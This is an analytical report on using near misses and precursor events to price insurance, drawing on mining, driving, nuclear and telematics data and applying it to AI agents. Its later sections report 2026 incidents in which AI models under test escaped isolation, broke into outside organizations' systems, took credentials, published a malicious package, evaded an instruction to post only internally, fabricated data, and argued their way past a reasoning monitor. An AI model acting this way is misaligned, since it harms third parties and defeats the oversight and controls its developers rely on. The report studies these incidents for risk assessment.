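*Crashes and crash‐surrogate events* models the chance that a dangerous event becomes a crash as a function of its circumstances, instead of assuming a fixed ratio of crashes to near misses. The predicted crash frequencies matched the observed ones reasonably well, but the test used only 13 crashes and 38 near-crashes.

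Another approach is to give more weight to the closest calls. This is difficult because a near-crash leaves no damage to measure and people differ widely in how severe they think it was, according to *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity*. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) used a structured protocol to rate 2,000 near-crashes from a larger driving study and compared them with crashes of four severity levels. Near-crashes were useful for modeling events of moderate and high severity. Researchers still need to improve the method for extreme crashes, according to the study, and extreme losses are the ones insurers most want help with.

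### Why the results conflict

The studies conflict partly because of who decides what to record. Suppose a careful builder has 100 minor accidents and records 80, while a careless one has 200 and records 40, so the careless builder looks twice as safe. Deaths are much harder to leave out, so a comparison of these two firms could easily make minor accidents appear to prevent deaths. The driving studies used cameras, which left less to people's discretion. The mining study also left less to discretion, since a collapsed roof is hard for a mine to overlook, although Yorio and Moore acknowledge that mines may underreport too.

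A low count can be a bad sign for the same reason. NASA's rate of reported near misses was among its lowest when the space shuttle *Columbia* launched on its final flight in 2003, according to Hayadan's *What your company can learn from NASA tragedies*. The type of foam loss that destroyed the shuttle had happened on at least seven earlier launches, which ended safely and which NASA had not recognized as near-catastrophes.

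A count of the wrong events would not predict severe accidents even if reporting improved. On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed through a vent stack, the vapor ignited, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

BP had paid close attention to its personal-injury rate, which mostly reflects accidents such as falls, strains and cuts. US Chemical Safety Board investigators found that the refinery's low injury rate had given BP a misleading picture of *process safety*, meaning the control of fires, explosions and toxic releases. Wearing gloves and holding the handrail reduce a worker's risk of everyday injury, but they don't prevent liquid from escaping a tower.

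The Board identified eight serious releases from the same vent system between 1994 and 2004. Two caused fires. In the other six, flammable vapor gathered at or near ground level and could have exploded if it had met a spark. An insurer with both the release and injury records should have given far more weight to these eight events than to a low count of minor injuries.

An AI deployer could make the same mistake with customer complaints. The accounting firm might log every badly worded email its agent sends and watch the number fall each quarter. It would learn very little about wrong transfers, because the faults that cause clumsy sentences are probably not the ones that cause the agent to attach a supplier's bank details to the wrong invoice.

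### How people judge a near miss

People can misjudge near misses even when every relevant event is reported. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff to rate the manager of an unmanned space mission who had skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw. In one version of the story, the mission succeeded. In another, the flaw caused a problem after launch, and the spacecraft kept working only because the sun happened to be in a favorable position. In a third, the spacecraft failed. Participants rated the manager saved by luck about as highly as the one whose mission succeeded, and both well above the one whose mission failed.

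Their next experiments tested whether near misses also change decisions. Participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and learned that a severe sandstorm was almost certain, with a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels if they drove through it. Half of them also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. Dillon, Tinsley and a colleague later reported in *Harvard Business Review* that about three-quarters of the people who knew about the earlier storms chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

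People in both groups still put the risk at 40%. The storms the rover survived had made them more comfortable with the risk without changing their estimate of it. A lower estimate might seem reasonable if the 40% figure came from only ten previous storms, with four failures, because three more safe passages would reduce it to 4 in 13, or 31%.

Near misses can also make people more cautious. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios about hurricanes and offshore oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated later danger and took fewer precautions. When they could see it as a disaster that almost happened, they took more precautions. The researchers call the first kind of near miss "resilient" and the second "vulnerable". AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article from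 an association of workplace health specialists, explains that these labels mostly describe how people see an event, and that the same event can often be seen either way.

Personality also affects how people interpret near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-question scale, developed with 298 online respondents, that measures how strongly a person tends toward one interpretation or the other. Scores on the scale predicted how people responded to a new near-miss scenario, so two underwriters could read the same list of events and set different prices.

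A list of near misses on which every entry ends with "no loss" can encourage an underwriter to find them reassuring. An underwriter may well be warier than a student with a simulated rover, and AIHA says that safety professionals are nearly alone in routinely seeing near misses as warnings. But NASA's staff had plenty of experience with dangerous systems, and they judged the manager who avoided failure by luck as leniently as the students did.

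A score for each event makes that harder. Suppose the accounting firm reports 20 wrong drafts. The software check stopped 19 of them, and the bank's phone call caught the one that the check missed. With the escalation probabilities from the earlier event tree, the 19 add up to 0.019 expected losses, while the last one adds 0.05, more than 70% of the total. An underwriter who skimmed the list would see 20 similar lines. The insurer could also ask the firm to describe what would have happened if the last safeguard had failed, which presents the event as a disaster that almost happened.

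### When near misses have predicted severe losses

The near misses that did carry information about severe accidents usually differed from the accident in one respect. The roof fell with nobody under it, or the car stopped a few feet short. At Texas City, the near misses lacked a spark. The equivalent for the accounting firm is a wrong transfer that reaches the bank and would go through if the employee on the other end of the phone were busy.

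The more convincing studies also counted events that a law or a machine had defined in advance, and adjusted for the amount of work done. Without the adjustment for hours worked, an insurer using the mining data would have arrived at a surcharge of 8% per near miss, when 2% was closer to the truth. An AI insurer would need to measure wrong drafts per thousand transfers and compare accounting firms with other accounting firms, so that it didn't charge them twice for the type of work they do.

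The insurer would then have to check the link against its own losses, which is the hardest part. Yorio and Moore had 668 mine-years with deaths. At the rate in the earlier pricing example, 0.0002 severe failures per policy-year, an insurer would need more than 3 million policy-years to see that many severe losses. For modest payment errors, at the 50 claims a year assumed earlier, it could learn within a few years whether firms with more wrong drafts also have more claims. Motor insurers, who price on hard braking and similar data, can likewise check those data against frequent ordinary crashes.

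Finding that near misses are linked to $50,000 errors would not establish that they are linked to $20 million errors. The insurer would still need engineers to judge whether the same faults could cause both, and the driving research suggests that near misses predict severe accidents less reliably than minor ones.

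## Insurers that already price on near misses and precursors

Since 1981, American Nuclear Insurers has used what it calls the Engineering Rating Factor to adjust each US nuclear plant's premium for events that usually cost the insurer nothing, such as automatic shutdowns and failures of safety systems. It is a pool of insurance companies and, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance*, the only one in the country that covers plants against claims from the public. Its data resemble those the NRC uses in its precursor analysis, but the insurer needs only a scorecard to process them.

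### How the Engineering Rating Factor works

According to slides from 2004, the insurer scores each plant from 0 to 10 on twelve indicators, using only public data. It averages the scores from the last three years, weighting the latest year 50%, the year before 33% and the oldest 17%. It then converts the result into a premium multiplier between 0.8 and 1.3. At the time, the average premium was $725,000, which the multiplier would lower to $580,000 for the best possible record and raise to $942,500 for the worst.

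The weights make a bad year count less over time. If a plant's score on one indicator worsens by six points for a single year, its average on that indicator is three points worse in the first year, two in the second and one in the third, before the bad year drops out. A plant therefore pays more for three years after an event, even if no one ever makes a claim.

The insurer sets the multipliers so that its total premium stays the same. If all plants started from the same base price, the maximum surcharges on two plants would pay for the maximum discounts on three others. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report to Congress on the nuclear liability law, confirms that the insurer compares each reactor's record with those of all the reactors it covers.

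The factor thus only ranks plants against one another, so it misses changes in their overall risk, which precursor counts are best at detecting. If safety-system failures doubled at every plant in the country next year, that would be strong evidence that risk had changed, but the ranking could stay the same and the insurer would collect the same total premium, which has to be set by other means.

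According to Arceneaux and colleagues, nuclear insurers set premiums mainly by underwriting judgment, because even after six decades the industry has too few losses to analyze. Underwriters consider a reactor's type, use, size, location, containment and operating history. Size and location usually affect the premium most. A large reactor near a city costs more to insure than a small one in the countryside, however well its staff run it.

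This helps to explain the insurers' old estimate of one serious accident in 400 reactor-years. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), whose author later led *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, traces the estimate to a 1981 study that derived it from the premiums insurers were charging. The Engineering Rating Factor can't have produced the estimate, because the factor began that same year and only moves money between plants.

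Trout treats the estimate as a success for the insurers, and the NRC's first precursor report gives that view some support. It put the rate for 1969–1979 at 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years, or about 1 in 435. But the worldwide record that Wheatley and colleagues used shows five damaged cores in about 15,000 reactor-years, or 1 in 3,000. By that count, the insurers' figure was about seven times too high, and the government's figure of 1 in 20,000 was about seven times too low. Reactors became safer after Three Mile Island, so the true rate in the 1970s was probably closer to the insurers' figure than the longer record suggests. A premium also normally includes expenses and a margin for caution, so reading it as a pure forecast makes the insurer look more pessimistic than it was.

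### What the factor rewards

In the 2004 version, shutdowns, safety-system failures and activations, and significant events together made up about a third of the score. Radioactive releases made up about half, because the insurer had linked them to its claims. A small release is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a neighbor who later falls ill may sue over it.

The insurer's engineers still think this way. In *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026), a podcast from the insurance broker WTW, the pool's director of specialty risk engineering, Seth Breitmaier, says inspections are meant to make a claim less likely and to make sure the insurer can defend one. He says inspectors look at areas such as release and groundwater monitoring, fire protection, waste, shipping and emergency response.

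So only about a third of the score concerned events that could lead to a severe accident, and those events have become rarer. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that each US reactor once had about seven automatic shutdowns a year, while by 2010 the average reactor had none. An industry account in the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* puts the early-1980s figure at six a year and also reports that most plants now have none.

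Having fewer shutdowns is good for the public but makes them a poorer measure for pricing. When the typical plant had seven a year, a plant with twice the normal rate would have had about 14, and an underwriter could have spotted it within a year or so. Suppose the normal rate is now 0.3 a year. An ordinary plant will have no shutdowns in 74% of years, and a plant with twice the rate will have none in 55%. In about four years out of ten, neither will have any, and an underwriter won't be able to tell them apart by counting shutdowns. An AI insurer could soon have the same problem, because developers will try hardest to eliminate whatever errors insurers decide to count.

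### Does the factor find the dangerous plants?

Trout reports that the factor correlates with NRC reports and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded after Three Mile Island to inspect its own plants. The correlation with NRC reports is unsurprising if the insurer takes much of its public data from the regulator. The correlation with INPO's index is better evidence, since INPO normally keeps the index private. But the insurer and INPO both look at how safety systems perform, so their scores would overlap even if neither could predict an accident.

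No US plant has had an accident like Three Mile Island since the factor began, so nobody can test whether plants with high multipliers go on to have more severe accidents.

The method may also have changed since 2004. Trout describes the factor as the product of site inspections, which doesn't fit a score built only on public data. American Nuclear Insurers says on its *Engineering for Safety* page that its inspections gather information for underwriting and rating, and supplement those of the NRC and INPO. Breitmaier told WTW that a failure to deal with natural hazards at a site could affect its engineering rating factor and ultimately its premium. The factor was therefore still in use in March 2026, and it seems to allow for an engineer's opinion as well as counts.

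### How much of the risk it prices

The insurer later refunds much of the surcharge. About 75% of each premium goes into a reserve that can pay only for claims and the cost of handling them. Ten years later, policyholders get back a share of it that depends on the whole industry's losses. The refund paid in 2018 came to about 92% of the reserve premiums from 2008, or 70% of the full premium.

In 2019 the average premium at a site with one reactor was $987,000, so the maximum surcharge of 30% would add about $296,000. If refunds are proportional to what each plant paid, and the 2018 rate holds, the insurers will return about $207,000 of that a decade later and keep the investment income. After the refund, the worst record in the country would cost a plant about $89,000 a year plus the lost interest. That seems unlikely to change how anyone runs a reactor, although a plant manager may still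 dislike explaining a bad score to the company's directors.

The policy also covers only the first part of the losses from a disaster. Its limit was $450 million in 2019 and is now $500 million. Above that, all reactor owners share the loss by paying retrospective premiums after the accident, up to about $158 million per reactor before a possible 5% surcharge. According to WTW, this second layer now totals just over $16 billion. In 2019 the insurer charged a flat $30,000 per reactor, regardless of operating record, to administer this layer and to cover the risk that some owners wouldn't pay.

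The insurance industry's main example of precursor pricing applies only to the first half-billion dollars of a loss. Above that, in the layer a catastrophe would reach, the nuclear industry agreed to share losses without trying to price each plant's risk. An AI insurer offering $25 million to $50 million of cover would be in a similar position to the insurer of that first layer. Near misses could help it rank customers by risk, but others would bear most of a catastrophic loss.

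### Confidential grades and the industry's mutual

A different insurer covers damage to the plants themselves. Arceneaux and colleagues note that American Nuclear Insurers left this business in the late 1990s to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by its policyholders.

In August 2010 INPO's president, Jim Ellis, and its former head, Zack Pate, appeared before the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which was looking for safety models for the oil industry to copy. In its report on the hearing, World Nuclear News said that INPO's numerical grade for a plant is "a consideration" in what the plant pays the industry's collective insurer. The report doesn't name the insurer, but the mutual is the obvious candidate because American Nuclear Insurers belongs to insurance companies, not utilities. The report also doesn't give a formula or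 the size of the effect, so it is good evidence that the link existed in 2010 but weak evidence of how much it mattered.

INPO bases its grades on inspections of every site every two years. According to the commission, a team of about 20 people, many of them from other utilities, spends five to six weeks on each inspection, including two at the site. Inspectors examine how staff handle simulated emergencies and whether the plant learns from its own mistakes. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5, which triggers a shutdown. About 40% of plants get a 1, most of the rest get a 2, and only 10% to 15% get a 3 or a 4. No plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

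Once a year, INPO's president reads the grades aloud to the heads of all the utilities in a private room. The commission writes that INPO shares assessment results only with utility chief executives and site managers, although it does tell the NRC about serious problems at a plant. That is hard to reconcile with an insurer using the grades in its pricing. Perhaps the commission didn't count a mutual insurer owned by the same utilities as an outsider.

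If so, mutual ownership solves the problem of getting utilities to disclose their faults, which a commercial insurer would struggle to do. A utility that reports its faults to the mutual is reporting them to its peers, who already know its grade and would share the cost of an accident. A commercial insurer has shareholders who gain when the premium goes up.

The inspections would be harder to copy because of their cost. Each one takes a team of 20 five or six weeks, or roughly two person-years. A reactor's operator can afford that, but an accounting firm that pays $50,000 for its liability cover can't. An insurer would need something closer to the scorecard for small deployers. If it used the same range of multipliers, the firm's premium would run from $40,000 to $65,000. A good near-miss record would save the firm $10,000, the same as the discount for a year without claims in the earlier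 example.

### Cars that record their drivers

Motor insurers can get near-miss data from millions of customers at low cost through *telematics*. A device in the car or an app on the driver's phone records hard braking, sharp cornering and fast acceleration. Montserrat Guillen, an insurance researcher, and colleagues have studied using such events to price motor insurance.

The advantage over claims comes from sheer frequency. The experience-rating formula gave a policyholder's own record a weight, Z. With the gamma distribution used earlier for precursor rates, where the prior acts like a record of a events in b years, that weight has a simple form:

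Z = T ÷ (T + b)

Suppose the average driver makes 0.05 claims a year, and the insurer's prior is equivalent to two claims in 40 years. After observing a driver for T years, the insurer gives the driver's own claims record a weight of Z = T ÷ (T + 40). After one year, Z is 1 ÷ 41, or about 2%, so the insurer charges the driver nearly the same as it would charge a stranger of the same age in the same town.

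If the average driver instead brakes hard 100 times a year, and drivers differ as much as before, the prior is equivalent to two events in 0.02 years. After one year, Z is 1 ÷ 1.02, or 98%, so the insurer can estimate how often this customer brakes hard almost entirely from the customer's own record.

An auto insurer that records hard braking can use its claims to test whether braking predicts crashes. With 100,000 drivers, it receives about 5,000 claims a year. If hard braking were unrelated to crashes, the fifth of drivers who brake hardest would make about 1,000 of those claims, give or take 30 or so. If they make 1,400, chance is not a plausible explanation, and the insurer has needed only one year of claims to establish the link. An AI insurer has far too few severe claims to run the same test.

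A raw count of events such as hard braking can still mislead, because a careful driver in a crowded city may brake hard more often than a careless one on empty roads. The insurer therefore has to adjust for where and how far each person drives. Most motor claims are also modest, and the driving research suggests that a link between such events and modest claims may not hold for the most severe crashes.

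Another difficulty is that drivers who know they brake hard can decline the device where it is optional. The insurer then has good data on its better customers and strongly suspects that the others are riskier. It can still reflect that suspicion in their premiums.

### What insurers do about near misses they never hear of

The National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), a workshop record, includes a conversation with Markus Gesmann, who co-founded a research firm that studies specialty insurance and reinsurance (insurance for insurers). His interviewer asked how insurers account for near misses when they learn about incidents but not about the times a policyholder was lucky. Gesmann agreed that this is a problem for insurers. He saw telematics, which uses sensors to monitor vehicles, as one remedy, and expected insurers to put similar sensors on container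 ships to count the dangerous storms each ship had narrowly avoided.

Without such data, insurers look for other signs of risk. Gesmann said that before covering a power plant, they send engineers to see how people run it and whether the control room is tidy. Insurers also compare new risks with ones they know. Lloyd's of London, the first to insure a car, treated it as a ship that navigated on land.

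Insurers sometimes start with almost no data. Gesmann described an early attempt to price midair collisions between airliners before any had occurred. A simple Bayesian model gave a chance of about 14% a year across all airlines. Between 1955 and 2015 there were 11 collisions that killed more than 100 people, or 18% a year, which is close to the estimate.

The model deserves less credit than it gets in the story. Five years without a collision, combined with a prior that treats every probability as equally likely, gives this kind of answer: (0 + 1) ÷ (5 + 2), or 14%. If the analyst had started with an estimate of about 1 in 100, the same five years would have barely changed it. Most of the answer came from the prior because five years without a collision provided very little information. A count of close encounters between airliners could have added evidence missing from the collision record.

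### Asking how a past event could have been worse

Insurers can also make more of the events they do know about. *Downward counterfactual analysis* takes a real event and asks how it could have turned out worse. The catastrophe modeler Gordon Woo developed the approach, and Lloyd's of London published a report on it in 2017. An ordinary loss record contains one outcome for each event. The counterfactual version replaces that outcome with a range, and weights each possible loss L by its probability q:

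average loss = q₁L₁ + q₂L₂ + … + qₖLₖ

This is the event tree again, except that the analyst starts from something that happened and works outward.

Such an exercise could have informed terrorism insurance before September 11, 2001. In February 1993 a truck bomb exploded in the garage under the World Trade Center and killed six people. The bombers had hoped to topple one tower onto the other. Trout writes that US insurers at the time typically included terrorism coverage in commercial policies at no extra charge, and that they changed little after attacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

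Suppose an underwriter in 1994 had judged that 98 out of 100 such bombings would cost about $500 million and that the other two would bring down a tower and cost $15 billion (the insured loss in 2001 was $32.5 billion). The average would be $790 million, almost 60% more than the typical bombing. The 2% is a guess, and another underwriter might have chosen 0.2%. But neither could have justified charging nothing for the risk of a collapse, and both would have noticed that one address could cost the industry $15 billion.

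After the attacks, insurers went to the other extreme. Many excluded terrorism, and the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Gesmann described the same habit more generally, saying that insurers see an opportunity after a disaster because customers' fear exceeds the actual risk. A near miss creates no such demand for cover, though the danger in the following years may be just as great.

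The method works best when modelers have data on how events vary. When a hurricane narrowly misses a city, they can shift its path slightly and calculate the damage, because they can judge which paths are plausible from a century of storm tracks. According to Gesmann, insurers recalculate their risks this way after each near miss. There is no comparable record for terrorism or for AI agents, whose faults may change with the next version.

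Looking only for worse outcomes also biases the average loss upward. The 1993 bomb might have failed to explode, and an analyst setting a price has to include such luckier outcomes too. The technique is probably more useful for estimating how large a loss could get, where luckier outcomes can be left out. Insurers use that estimate to decide how much cover to sell and which exclusions to write.

Insurers also have to believe the result. About 30 years before the workshop, the modeler Karen Clark warned them that a major hurricane could hit Florida. They ignored the warning until Hurricane Andrew hit the state, then rebuilt their methods around models like hers. An acquaintance of Gesmann's interviewer had a similar experience with pandemic insurance. Reinsurers studied the idea at length, but none offered the product.

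According to Trout, insurers tend to price a risk fairly well once they recognize it, even with little data, and fail badly when it never occurs to them. Life insurers had models of epidemics and came through Covid-19 in reasonable shape. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not expected long lockdowns and took heavy losses, some on policies they believed excluded pandemics. On this view, near misses are useful mainly because they alert insurers to risks they had not considered. For example, if a faulty AI update affected 20 customers, an insurer could ask what would have happened if it had reached every customer on the last working day of the month.

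### Who supplies the data

None of these methods requires a policyholder to volunteer its own near misses to the company that sets its premium:

| Method | What the insurer counts | How it finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering Rating Factor | Shutdowns, safety-system failures, radioactive releases | Public data, under compulsory reporting; site inspections |
| Nuclear mutual | INPO's grade for each plant | Inspections by industry peers |
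| Motor telematics | Hard braking, cornering, acceleration | Automatic recording |
| Hurricane models | Storms that missed | Records of storm tracks |

The nuclear insurers also have the advantage that a plant can't easily leave over a multiplier it dislikes, because the law requires commercial reactors to carry liability cover and only one pool sells it. In a competitive market, an insurer that charges customers more for near misses may lose them to a rival that doesn't ask about near misses and will look cheaper until the first large loss.

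The accounting firm's blocked transfer mostly doesn't fit the table. The firm has no duty to report it, and the insurer can't see the payment system's log unless the policy provides for it. Proposals for AI cover are only beginning to include usage data of that kind. The firm could tell the insurer about the transfer in a notice of circumstances, but only if it decided that a claim might follow, and in March it had little reason to expect one because the client's money was still in the account.

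## The record of AI near misses so far

The public learns about AI near misses mostly from news reports and from a few developers that caught their own models misbehaving. The share from developers grew suddenly in the summer of 2026, after models under test broke into other companies' computers. Nobody keeps a public list of some other near misses, such as blocked transfers at accounting firms.

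### Intrusions during tests

In May 2026 OpenAI was training research models in closed environments, many of which had no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on May 12 the models found a way to leave one another messages, and on May 26 they found a way to reach the internet. An internal team saw signs of both in late May. But when the models caused an outage in early July, the leaders who handled it did not know about the message board or understand what the messages meant. OpenAI repaired the faults it knew of and resumed testing. By July 11 its models were inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for the answers to a test of hacking skill.

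Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19. Its staff linked it to Hugging Face the next day, and the company disclosed its role on July 21, eight weeks after the first unauthorized internet access. The models had taken credentials and a limited amount of private data. OpenAI (2026) reported in a July 28 update that the models had also used four accounts on four other services, and Fortune (2026) confirmed that the cloud company Modal Labs was among those affected.

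The July intrusion did some harm, so it was more than a near miss, but it was also a precursor to something worse. The internet access in May seems to have been a true near miss. It came more than six weeks before the harm, the kind of warning an insurer would hope for. As with the helicopter route near Washington, people inside the organization had the information and did not act on it in time.

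OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on July 23 and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, staff had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into a real organization, the earliest in April. The instructions for each test told the model that it had no internet access, but a testing partner's environment was connected by mistake. Anthropic notified the organizations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The two organizations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

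That search missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth intrusion, from January, while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the company found no other case as severe. All four of its known intrusions came to light only because someone searched old logs, and the January one had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

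| Event in 2026 | When it happened | Who noticed first | When it became public | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models enter Hugging Face's systems | July | Hugging Face | July 16 | Credentials and limited private data taken |
| Claude models enter three organizations' systems | From April | Anthropic, in old logs | July 30 | Credentials and data taken, records deleted |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | January | Anthropic, in old logs | September | Unauthorized access |
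| OpenAI model exploits a real website in a partner's test | Not stated | The testing partner | August 4 | Nothing found beyond the site's own data |
| Models leave the UK AI Security Institute's test range | From July 25 | The institute's monitoring | August 4 | None found from OpenAI's model |
| OpenAI research model gains limited internet access | September 20 | OpenAI's monitoring | By November 18 | None reported |

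The UK institute, a government body that tests AI models, stopped its tests within about an hour of noticing unusual data transfers on July 28 and told OpenAI on August 3. OpenAI (2026) says that two of the 19 events involved its model GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another lab's models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in the institute's tests. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* mentions that Meta has disclosed an intrusion of its own. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems during tests.

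An insurer shouldn't treat these incidents as independent observations. One testing partner, Irregular, built the environments behind all four Anthropic incidents and the website incident at OpenAI, and it told OpenAI that other labs had run into related problems in the same environment. Four of the seven Claude runs attacked the same target. The list also includes only labs that looked for such incidents. Anthropic's count of these intrusions rose from zero to four between July and September, although all four had happened earlier.

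### Pauses, and cases without a victim

OpenAI paused work several times in 2026 because of events like these. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one case from the company's internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. Staff had told the model to post its results only on the company's Slack. The model spent an hour getting around its restrictions, then posted the results on a public website. Nobody was hurt, and several outside researchers used the model's method to set new records. OpenAI still paused access to the model after this and other behavior that its tests had not anticipated. After the Hugging Face intrusion, it also paused some training of models meant for release.

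The event of September 20 led OpenAI to stop training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, until October 1, a pause covered in its *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the company's monitoring caught the model after it had used a configuration error to reach the internet. The pause may be more informative to an insurer than the written account, because halting training of the best models for that long is expensive and a company is unlikely to do it for an event it considers trivial.

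Events with no victim are much easier to leave out of the record. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes OpenAI agents that wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face intrusion. SiliconANGLE quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had historically treated misalignment (AI behavior that departs from what people intended) as a research question. The company followed its security procedures for the intrusion but expected to describe cases like the wiki in research publications.

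On September 16 OpenAI published a voluntary framework for disclosing such cases, along with six more cases. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company aims to disclose simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, usually ones that involve other companies, will take longer. In one of the six cases, a model made up earnings data when it couldn't find the real figures. In another, agents uploaded a workbook to public websites despite instructions to use only local files.

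Fried and Sabin date the earliest case to October 2025, but OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says the company observed all six cases in the previous six months. If both are right, at least four months passed before anyone noticed the first one. A deadline that starts when staff flag an event would not shorten that part of the delay.

### One incident, scored as a nuclear analyst would score it

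Anthropic's reports have enough detail for a rough precursor analysis. In the case with the most serious model behavior, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python tools. Fifteen real systems ran the package. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used credentials from that system to enter the company's database.

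An analyst first has to name the accident to avoid, as the NRC did with core damage. Suppose it is a malicious program, released by an AI agent, that causes $100 million of damage before anyone stops it. The initiating event is a hacking test in an environment that was connected to the internet by mistake. Several safeguards stood between the test and the accident:

| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
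| Isolation of the test from the internet | Failed |
| Checks of the environment before the test | Missed the open connection |
| Live monitoring, and the filters on Anthropic's commercial products | Not running |
| The model's own judgment | Failed |
| The scanning company's protection against malicious packages | Failed |
| PyPI's security systems | Held, removing the package after about an hour |

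With those failures taken as given, three more things would have had to go wrong:

escalation = P(removal comes too late) × P(the package reaches important systems) × P(the model does great damage there)

Nobody can supply any of the three probabilities. If each could range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2, their product could be anywhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 8. The low end would barely qualify the event as a precursor under the NRC's thresholds, while the high end is 125 times the level at which the agency reports a precursor to Congress.

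The only observation relevant to the first probability is a removal that took about an hour. PyPI's operators presumably know how quickly they remove malicious packages that people upload, but an agent may try again more often than a person would. Mythos 5 published three versions of its package. If each version independently had a 10% chance of escaping prompt removal, the chance that at least one would escape is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

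The second probability is also hard to estimate. Fifteen systems ran the package in an hour, which would be 360 in a day at the same pace, but some of the first were automatic scanners, so the pace is a poor guide to how many ordinary businesses would have installed it. On the third probability, Anthropic found that the model never pursued anything except the exercise, and there is no record of what happens when a model with a different aim has the same access.

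There is slightly more evidence on frequency. The July review found six intruding runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. That rate applies to models that had been told to hack something and had their usual safeguards turned off. Anthropic reports that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three of the July cases. OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same hacking test more than 100-fold. An insurer of accounting firms therefore can't use the July rate, except perhaps as a very loose upper limit.

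AI developers can restart a model from the middle of a recorded event as many times as they like, whereas nobody can rerun Three Mile Island to see how often the relief valve would have stuck open. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack when it realized that the target was real. Anthropic reran the event from partway through, and in most of the reruns the model continued the attack. The good outcome was therefore largely luck, but a simple incident log would have recorded it as a safeguard that worked.

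Anthropic also built an artificial version of the Mythos 5 test. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of trials, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in about 30%. Nothing the labs have published on these incidents comes closer to a measured probability that a model's judgment will fail. Anthropic acknowledges that the figures have a weakness because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

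Multiplying the safeguards' failure rates would also be a mistake, because one cause could defeat two of them. Mythos 5 argued in its written reasoning that the internet it had reached was a simulation. When Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads such reasoning after the fact, the monitor accepted the argument and let the incident pass. Suppose a model's judgment fails in 30% of such tests and the monitor misses 10% of dangerous runs overall. If the failures were independent, both would fail in 3% of tests. If the monitor instead misses only runs in which faulty reasoning has already misled the model, both could fail in as many as 10%.

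Anthropic's explanation of the event has also changed since the first report. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. In September it withdrew that view, attributed the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness, and said it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's stated beliefs. An insurer that had classified the event as misconfigured test equipment would have had to reclassify it six weeks later under a category of failure that affects every customer using the model.

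### What the public databases count

The AI Incident Database, which a nonprofit runs, is the best-known public collection. It accepts reports of alleged harms and near harms in which an AI system played a part. Anyone can submit a case, and editors review it, usually using news articles. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 new incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than in 2023.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that depends even more directly on the press. Its software scans news from around the world, groups articles about the same event, and separates incidents, which caused harm, from hazards, which could plausibly have caused harm. Its tally of hazards is the nearest thing to an official count of AI near misses.

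Both collections are useful for finding types of failure that an insurer hasn't thought of. They are poor measures of frequency, because a near miss is included only if somebody tells a journalist about it and the journalist finds it interesting enough to write about. All seven Claude runs would be missing from any news-based count if Anthropic had not searched its logs and published what it found. The accounting firm's blocked transfer will not appear in either collection.

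News coverage also depends on what reporters find newsworthy at the time. A chatbot that invented a refund policy made the news in 2024, but the hundredth such case probably wouldn't. After a dramatic event like the Hugging Face intrusion, reporters look harder for similar ones and companies find it easier to admit to them, so the count for August 2026 would have risen even if models had behaved no worse than in June.

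### Incidents per unit of use

A raw count also doesn't adjust for growth in AI use. In an appendix to their insurance report, Trout and colleagues divide an index of public incidents by an index of usage. The ratio fell about 80% from 2023 to 2025, because incidents roughly quadrupled while usage grew about 20-fold.

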